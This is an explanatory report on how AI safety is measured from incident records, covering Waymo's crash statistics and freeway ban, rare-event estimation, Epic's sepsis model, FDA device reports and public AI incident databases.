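Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo uses these reports to count its own crashes. For human drivers, it counts the crashes in police records from the counties where it operates, and divides that number by official estimates of the miles people drive there.

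It then adjusts the human figures to make the comparison fairer. It leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

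Even the choice of what to count can distort the result. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. If a Waymo car drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car, Waymo's record shows one crash in 100 miles, which looks twice as bad although the risk to each car is the same. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and the human drivers it compares them with. It includes crashes that were the other driver's fault, and injuries to anyone involved.

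| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row compares roughly 180 Waymo crashes with the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The improvement is still large, but 95% is an imprecise estimate of it.

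Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in Atlanta, meaning that its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles there. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet no safer than the city's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Waymo has also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, so the upper limit there is less than a third of the human rate.

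### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used a different method for its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They judged that only 22% would have been reported. The rest included many bumps that a human driver would have ignored.

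Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed the screening. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. Judging crashes from short and partly redacted descriptions is subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. But the two studies handle unreported crashes very differently and still agree on injuries, which is good evidence that the difference is real.

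Some of the reduction in crashes with injuries may come from cars being empty, since a crash then has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody inside. About 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags inflate have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

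The choice of comparison group is harder to settle. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a car "safe". Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that the right comparison is with the professional drivers whom robotaxis would replace. Open Plans, a campaign group, and researchers at Hunter College calculated that Waymo's cars had crashes with deaths or serious injuries 1.5 times as often as New York's hired cars. But the Waymo side of this comparison contained only three crashes, and the researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

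Although the figure has been retracted, the comparison between Waymo and taxi drivers still matters to somebody choosing between a taxi and a robotaxi. A city trying to reduce road injuries might care more about how Waymo compares with the average driver, especially if some passengers would otherwise drive themselves. Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

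Other robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says the companies' safety claims therefore have no common yardstick. Public databases of AI incidents also record incidents without recording how much the systems are used.

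### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total of 271 million miles is just short of the 275 million in the RAND example, and even 275 million would be enough only if nobody had died.

That example used the death rate for all American roads, but fatal crash rates differ on city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving, excluding freeways, in the urban areas they studied, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's mileage would be enough to show an improvement on this higher rate if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash. With two, the upper limit would rise to 2.3, above the human rate, and the improvement would no longer be clear. The researchers found no fatal crashes involving automated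 cars up to the end of 2024, but Waymo's cars have driven most of their miles since then.

To study fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to have them, Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software does not repeat some deadly human mistakes. But the test included only crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crashes that only a driverless car would have.

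### Roadworks, police and school buses

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere too. It had allowed its cars on them in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

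These events do not contradict the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Waymo also said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing, Fortune reported that month. The incidents would therefore not have counted as crashes on any road. A car can drive past a row of traffic cones many times without hitting a worker, so anyone who looked only at crash rates would not have learned of the danger until somebody was injured.

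The earlier events were a much better warning. The DMV had already seen similar incidents on 18 May, and the problem continued despite a restriction and corrective steps by Waymo. So by the autumn, both the company and the regulator had records of earlier incidents with the same cause as what followed. They would have learned nothing more about freeway closures from more miles on city streets. They needed to know how the cars behaved at closures after the correction, and how many closures the cars had met.

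The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may notice the cones. The Burlingame incident, with three driverless cars in one closure, was closer to one error repeated three times than to three separate errors. For faults of this kind, a million miles of similar driving provide less evidence than a million independent trials would.

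Waymo had a comparable problem in Austin in the autumn of 2025. The local school district reported that the company's cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing. The district recorded more cases after Waymo updated its software, and Waymo issued a recall that December. Here too, the evidence came from people watching for a particular violation, not from crash statistics. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had issued two further safety recalls by 30 November 2026, one of which did not yet have a fix.

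An average can obscure a serious event that it includes. Teoh and colleagues mention that the NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In Waymo's figures, this crash has the same weight as any other with a minor injury, but an investigator would want to know whether the car had allowed for children near a school.

### The chance of something new

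The rule of three works for an event that somebody has already thought of, such as a death or a collision with a worker. Organisations also worry about events that nobody has foreseen. Each kind may be very rare, but if there are hundreds of kinds, one of them may happen fairly soon.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this chance while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of types of event seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events:

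chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / total events

In an invented example, a company's delivery robots have had 50 incidents. In 20 of them a robot stopped for no reason, in 12 it blocked a driveway, in eight it took the wrong path, in four it tipped over and in two it ran out of power. The other four incidents were each the only one of their type. One robot drove into floodwater, one joined a parade, one snagged a fallen cable and one frightened a horse. Dividing the four types seen only once by the 50 incidents gives 8%, so the company should expect about one in 12 of its next incidents to be of a kind it has not seen.

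Removing each incident from the list in turn shows why this works. Each of the four one-off incidents has no other incident of its type on the list, so it would have surprised someone who knew only the other 49. Surprises therefore make up four in 50.

The estimate depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If it files the parade and the cable together as "obstructions", only two types remain with a single incident, and the estimate falls from 8% to 4%, although the robots are no safer. Waymo groups its crashes into 11 types, one of which is "all others". A new kind of crash could be filed there and not be counted as a new type. The estimate also does not show what the next new type will be, or whether it will be minor or fatal.

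### Why no formula can promise an accurate answer

For a large organisation, the chance of a new type of event may be very small, so the relative size of the error matters. If the true figure is one in 100,000, an estimate of one in 1,000 is wrong by less than 0.1 percentage points, but it is 100 times too high and could lead a company to spend money on the wrong precautions. An estimate 100 times too low could make the company dangerously confident.

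Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can always estimate this chance to a given relative accuracy if it uses only the record and makes no assumptions about how common the different types are. The "missing mass" is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared.

The proof relies on the fact that two different worlds can produce the same record. In a simple example from the paper, with numbers added here, a company has had 1,000 incidents, all of one familiar type. Whether the chance of each incident being some other type is one in a million or one in 100 million, the company would almost certainly have this same record. Any formula based on the record must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, but the right answers differ by a factor of 100.

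The two worlds in this simple case depend on the number of incidents. Mossel and Ohannessian showed that even if the world stays fixed as the record grows, no formula works in every such world. They began with a series of types in which the first makes up half of all events, the second a quarter, and so on. They then replaced each of the rarer types with a pair of new types, giving a quarter of its probability to one and three-quarters to the other. Which type gets the larger share is a separate choice for each pair.

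For certain record lengths, there is always some chance that the record contains every type up to the first member of a pair and none beyond it. The record is then the same whichever way the pair was split, but the probability still unseen is 1.4 times as large under one split as under the other, so no estimate can be close to both. The researchers chose the split for each pair in turn to make the formula do badly, and so built a single fixed world in which it keeps failing as the record grows.

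The theorem guarantees only tiny failures, with a relative error of more than one part in 10,000 and a probability of more than one in 10,000, so it does not show that every estimate is badly wrong. Mossel and Ohannessian did not look for the largest values that would work. Good-Turing does well when rare types become rarer only slowly, so that one-off events keep turning up. It fails when they become rarer as quickly as in the halving example. Somebody who knew that events followed that halving pattern could use the common types to work out the rare ones. But a company rarely has a good reason to assume any such pattern for its accidents, and its own record contains little evidence about the types it has never seen.

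### New software, new cities and new roads

Both calculations assume that future events will occur under the same conditions as past ones. Waymo changes its software, moves into new cities and takes on new kinds of driving, and each change makes that assumption less likely to hold.

Waymo's figures combine all the versions of its software. At more than 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, the fleet would need almost 16 months without a death to meet the RAND threshold of 275 million miles. If Waymo replaces a version sooner, that version cannot meet the threshold on its own. Waymo could check a new version for serious injuries in less than four weeks if that version ran on the whole fleet, because about 14 million miles without a crash that causes serious injury would be enough to beat the human rate.

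Waymo defends combining the versions by pointing out that splitting the miles into smaller groups makes each result less certain, and that researchers who study automatic braking routinely combine systems from different manufacturers. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes in 220 million miles up to the end of March, and the figure was the same three months and about 50 million miles later. The unchanged figure is some evidence that updates have not made the cars much worse.

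But a running total changes slowly. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled during those last three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%, which a reader could easily overlook. Waymo lets anyone download its list of crashes, so a researcher could calculate a separate rate for each quarter.

New cities bring different risks. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's advantage also varies, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. The company's analysis covers five areas, none with much snow, but Waymo already operates in more than a dozen. Experience from Phoenix is relevant to a snowy city, because pedestrians and red lights are much the same, but it provides little evidence of how well the cars brake on ice or follow lane markings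 under snow.

The Good-Turing estimate can also mislead when a system changes, because it can fall even as the old record becomes a poorer guide to future incidents. Suppose the invented delivery company updates its robots so that they no longer drive into floodwater, and removes that incident from its list. Three one-off types remain among 49 incidents, and the estimate falls from 8% to about 6%. Yet the update may have introduced a fault that nobody has seen, and moving the robots to a city with trams would make new types of incident possible.

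An office can change the conditions its AI system works under even faster, by giving it access to another database or asking it to send emails instead of drafting them. The office can still use its earlier record, but it should treat the new task as having almost no record of its own. California's DMV made a similar distinction with Waymo. It took the cars off freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem, but let them continue on city streets, where they had driven most of their miles.

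## AI in hospitals: failures that leave no incident report

Failures of AI in hospitals can be harder to count than Waymo's crashes, because when a system fails to warn of an illness, there may be no event to record. Such a failure can happen several times a day without anyone reporting it, even in a hospital whose staff report other incidents diligently.

### Millions of reports, few investigations

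In the early 2000s, health services around the world copied the reporting systems that had worked for airlines. By the middle of the 2010s, England's National Reporting and Learning System was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, but there was little evidence that this reporting had made care safer.

Carl Macrae, who later developed SOTEC, argued in 2016 that health services had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to safety. In an airline, a report is a brief and often inaccurate prompt for investigators, who find out what happened and work with staff to make changes. Aviation had decades of practice at investigating and making changes before it began to collect reports. Health services had no such tradition and concentrated on gathering and classifying reports. They asked staff to report anything unintended that could have caused harm, so falls made up about a fifth of 1.7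 million English reports, although hospitals could have counted ordinary falls in other ways. Managers also treated the totals as a measure of safety, which voluntary reports cannot provide.

England has since replaced its system with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which started in July 2021 and took over completely in mid-2024. Staff now send reports directly instead of waiting for their hospital to upload a batch. The median delay between an incident and its entry in the national system used to be 18 to 32 days, but most reports now arrive on the day of the incident, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*. Monthly reports also rose from about 195,000 in the first half of 2021 to about 250,000 in the second half of 2024.

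The monthly number of incidents recorded as fatal rose from 558 under the old reporting system to 1,273 under the new one. NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm increased. Possible reasons for the rise include that hospitals used to check the recorded level of harm before uploading a report, and that many people are still getting used to the new form. If a change of software can more than double the number of incidents recorded as fatal, counts of minor incidents are an even less reliable guide to safety.

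Investigations are still scarce. Hospital trusts carry out up to 3,000 a year, about one for every 1,000 recorded incidents, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025). The review also expresses doubt that more inquiries would help. It found relatively small improvements in safety after a decade of heavy spending, and cites a public inquiry's count of more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 earlier inquiries. Most recommendations to the health service come without an estimate of their cost or effect.

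Trusts also have a new framework for deciding how to respond to incidents. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, examined how they use it in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. HSSIB found that staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals, but many lacked the time or skill to investigate in the new way. Some relied on written statements because they had no time for interviews, and some attended training in their own time. This is consistent with Macrae's view that the problem is too little investigation rather than too few reports.

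Many problems in hospitals never reach the incident reporting system. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario. Most fixed the problems they could solve on the spot and did not report them. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because no patient had come to harm. A nurse who dismisses a false alarm from an AI system is also solving a problem on the spot, and may not report it either.

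### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to diagnose while it is developing.

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model to give doctors earlier warning. Every 15 minutes the model scored each patient using data in their record, and a high score could set off an alert. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software for their patient records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had tested it properly.

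Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in their own health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They worked out which patients had developed sepsis, using official surveillance criteria and a combination of billing codes and clinical signs. They compared these cases with the model's earlier scores, leaving out scores that came too late to be predictions. In the table, a score of 6 or more counts as an alert.

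| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. Patients without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, only slightly below the 6.6% for all patients.

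Doctors promptly gave antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. The alert could have pointed to a delay in treatment for the other 183, or one in every 38 patients the model flagged, correctly or not.

Epic had reported better results. The usual measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. Epic reported 76 to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%.

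According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore trained the model to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

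The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In a later study that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

### Why nobody reports a missing alert

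The 1,709 missed cases amount to about five a day across the Michigan health system. To the staff on duty, each would have looked like a patient becoming ill, which happens in every hospital. If a patient died after late treatment, an investigator might check when a nurse had last taken her temperature, but would have little reason to look up the score the software had given her.

An investigator who found that a warning system had missed a patient could not call that a malfunction, because nobody expects such a system to catch every case. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If she turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate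 to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, something is wrong with the model, and nobody could find the error in a single patient's record.

False alarms are easier to notice. Michigan had about 19 a day, counting each flagged stay once. But each took up only a little time, and a doctor who dismissed one had no injury to report.

The sepsis model eventually entered the public AI Incident Database as a single incident. The database's *Report 3012* is a 2022 press article that covers Epic's changes to the model and mentions the Michigan study. Researchers had to find the problem before anyone could add it to the database.

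The Michigan study measured the model's accuracy and did not show that the model had injured anyone. The model could have injured patients if doctors trusted a score that was too low, or if false alarms took up time that another patient needed. To find out whether it did, a hospital would have to study how its staff responded to the scores.

### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted an international definition of sepsis. Hospitals could adjust the new version using their own patients' records.

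*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82 to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65 to 84% for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the original.

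The study also shows why one hospital cannot rely on another's test. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The original version's performance also varied between hospitals, and was worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

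The new version cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count result. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and before the result was available. If the new version catches 60% of the other patients, it gives a warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Epic cited the study in 2026 when it responded to a critical review of its prediction tools. A spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the research in the review concerned first-generation models. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first-generation sepsis model, while 95, with 731 hospitals, had the new version. Michigan used the first-generation model to trigger alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. Wong and colleagues mention that the hospitals in their study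 depended on these models for clinical care, which may be one reason a hospital keeps an alert it knows to be poor.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The FDA keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues looked for reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Their data cover 823 devices and only 943 reports.

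Two products account for 63% of the reports. A laboratory system that identifies microbes in patients' samples has 319, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app has 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the total, but the counts in their table give 82% for the top four product types. Either way, the reports contain almost no information about most AI devices. They also don't show that the two leading products are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how much each device is used, and these manufacturers may be more careful about reporting.

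Many of the reports have little to do with AI. Two describe deaths of people who used the glucose monitor, with no sign in either report that the monitor was to blame. Another user of the monitor got a wrong reading from expired test strips. One injury report concerns a patient who was wrongly cleared after a heart scan, an error the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely would rank near the bottom by number of reports, with only two, but in both cases an emergency alert did not reach the intended staff.

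All 943 reports omit the location of the event, and 73% omit whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. These details matter for AI because a model can work well for one group of patients or users and badly for another.

The reporting form has no place to record some of the most typical AI failures. In *concept drift*, the link between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes over time or between places; it may differ between New York and California, for example. In *covariate shift*, the patients change, as when a hospital uses a model trained on obese younger men for older men who are not obese. Either can make a model less accurate without any malfunction. A model may also give two very similar patients different results, which nobody would discover without comparing them. Doctors who ignore a tool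 because it is so unhelpful are unlikely to report that to its manufacturer.

The categories are crude even for problems that people do report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports by an international list of 27 main types of device problem. One of the 27 covers software, including both ordinary programs and AI.

A regulator could mistake the small number of reports for evidence that AI medical devices are safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had reported adverse events, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. But manufacturers had recalled 5.8%, so at least a few of the recalled devices had no reported adverse event.

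Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report to the FDA every three months on a model's performance and on any changes in its training data or conditions of use. They also discuss labels that state which patients a manufacturer tested a model on. The US health department has adopted a rule requiring similar labels for some prediction tools in patient-record software. A hospital can learn from such a label that its patients differ from those in the test, but not that the model has become less accurate since then. The manufacturer may not know either, because the hospital has the patients' records.

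### Measuring results against outcomes

Researchers could calculate how many cases the sepsis model had missed because hospitals had stored every score, including the low ones, and the records later showed which patients had sepsis. They could not have learned this from any number of incident reports.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy still depends on how the hospital defines sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The model ran for more than five months without staff seeing its scores. Among 198,494 visits, there were 5,832 cases of sepsis under the international definition, and the model ranked patients correctly 89% of the time. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, there were 3,881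 cases and the model was correct 85% of the time. Under one based on hospital quality rules, there were 2,366 cases and it was correct 94% of the time.

The result also depends on which patients the test includes. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the 89% fell to 75%. Doctors most need help telling who is at risk among these admitted patients.

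Some failures do not appear in outcome data either. Under the international definition as researchers apply it to hospital records, a patient counts as a sepsis case only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors miss a case, it is not recorded as a model error. Alerts can also distort the data by prompting a doctor to order the tests and drugs that turn a patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids the effect entirely, but patients cannot benefit from the alerts during the test.

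A sepsis alert system's accuracy does not show whether it reduces deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies of various alert systems and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced them. Those hospitals may also have improved their care in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to reject a system just because most of its alerts are false. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether Epic's new version reduces deaths.

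Measuring outcomes takes a lot of skilled work. Mass General Brigham's staff matched Epic's inputs to their own records, trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked 35 patients' records by hand. Because results vary so much from place to place, other hospitals would have to do much of this themselves and repeat the measurement whenever the model or their patients changed.

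Small hospitals also have too few cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases its model catches, to within five percentage points either way. If the true share is about 60%, it needs roughly 370 cases:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

Michigan has that many cases in about five weeks. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so each would need more than three years to reach that number, by which time Epic might have replaced the model. They could pool their data with other small hospitals, but this would help only if the hospitals had similar patients.

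Published tests have also been slow to appear. The Michigan study came out three years after Epic released the original model, and the first large test of the new version at several health systems came out more than three years after that version's release. But Emory's part of that test needed only two months of patient data, so a large hospital that routinely checked its model could have learned how well it worked much sooner.

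Language models are harder to check in this way. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with a later diagnosis, but if a language model leaves an allergy out of its summary of a patient's notes, the mistake may not show until somebody prescribes the wrong drug. Staff would then probably report a medication error without mentioning the summary. To find such omissions earlier, a hospital could have clinicians compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes, but this would take up their time for as long as the hospital used the model.

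Incident reports are still better than monthly accuracy figures for finding rare faults. The two reports about the heart monitoring system were enough to show that its emergency alerts could fail to reach staff. Two failures among thousands of alerts would hardly have changed such a figure.

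## Public AI incident databases and reporting laws: what gets recorded

A hospital can check an AI system against its own patients' records, but information about AI failures in other organisations comes mostly from news stories, which researchers and volunteers collect in public databases. Some governments also require AI companies to report incidents, but these laws cover few companies and apply mainly after serious harm.

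### From news story to record

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that engineers, product managers and risk officers could learn from other companies' failures, as airlines learn from one another's accidents. The project also borrowed from cybersecurity the idea of a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The database held more than 750 incidents in 2024 and 962 in March 2025, and its numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026. These counts don't show how much of the growth comes from more failures, wider use of AI or more active contributors.

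In Incident 1695, an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The software incorrectly wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The broadcaster ABC published her story on 14 August 2026.

Anyone can submit a link to such a story through the database's website. An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident, meaning any alleged harm or close call involving an AI system. A plausible argument that somebody was harmed is enough. If the database already has the event, the editor adds the story to the existing entry. Green's case was new, so it got its own number. Its title includes the word "Reportedly" because the editors rely on published accounts and do not investigate. They also record who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

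Classification is a separate step that many incidents never reach. The database hosts several taxonomies, or sets of categories. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm and separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. Green's distress would probably count as intangible. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. Classifiers label each answer "known" or "potential". Someone classifying Green's case from a news story could probably give only a potential cause.

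The entry appeared on 18 September, five weeks after ABC's story. Other entries take much longer. On 16 September, the database added a story from October 2022 about a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. Anyone counting entries by the date they appeared would place that event in the wrong year. The case also shows how broad the definition of an incident is, because the reader worked as intended and the officer abused it.

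### What the other databases admit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor uses software to search news sites for reports of incidents and classify them. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that these databases use.

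| Database | How it finds events | Which harm it admits | Near misses and possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, checked by editors | Any plausible harm, even if only alleged | Near misses count as incidents, and dangers that have not yet led to an event go in a separate list of "issues" |
| OECD monitor | Automated search of the news | Harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Listed separately as hazards |
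| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Harm from a sudden event that has become public | Included as incidents |

Uber's self-driving cars reportedly ran red lights. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 8, although nobody was hurt. Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard rather than an incident, while AIAAIC could record it as an incident because the cars might have hit someone.

Harm that builds up slowly can be hard to fit into a definition of an incident. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The OECD's definition allows for a series of events like this one, but AIAAIC's requires an event to be "sudden", which fits this case badly.

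### Press coverage, missing causes and double counting

Two studies have examined the AI Incident Database closely. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) looked for entries that were hard to handle under the editing rules. They grouped the difficulties into four kinds: unclear timing, repeated failures, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody can establish. The group includes McGregor and editors of the database, so they know its problems at first hand, but they did not measure how often each one occurs.

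For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded all 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, then read every report on the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a response.

According to both studies, the database depends heavily on the press. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and almost all the reports are in English. Most contributors have submitted only one report, but a few, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds each. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors. Incidents have between one and 58 reports each, but these counts do not measure public interest.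 One frequent contributor told the researchers about stopping the search for articles when new ones add nothing or time runs out.

This selection probably affects near misses most. If an employee stops an AI system from paying the wrong supplier, there is no victim to call a newspaper. A press-based database is therefore least likely to receive reports like the one United's crew made in 1974. Green's case reached the press because she found out about a false statement in her record. A patient would find it harder to notice something the software had left out.

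The entries seldom explain why a system failed. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that editors cannot get from facts that no longer exist. A company may know how it configured a model but not disclose it. In other cases, nobody kept the logs, or somebody deleted them. A model's developer may also not know what data and instructions a customer gave it. Even with full access, an investigator might be unable to establish that the harm would not have happened without the AI system.

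Since 2023 the editors have tried to fill this gap by recording responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 reports labelled as responses did not meet the database's own definition. Most recorded what victims, legislators or other outsiders had said, or what a company had told a journalist who asked. After the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, for instance, a company spokesperson said that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. Only five reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. In these, the companies said they intended to learn, but not what they had learned or would change.

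Macrae could identify 24 patterns in the Uber crash because the NTSB had already published the car's logs and details of the company's internal arrangements. Few incidents in McGregor's incident database have been officially investigated. McGregor modelled the database on aviation's shared record but had no investigators to supply it with findings. Health services had a similar problem when they collected reports without enough people to follow them up.

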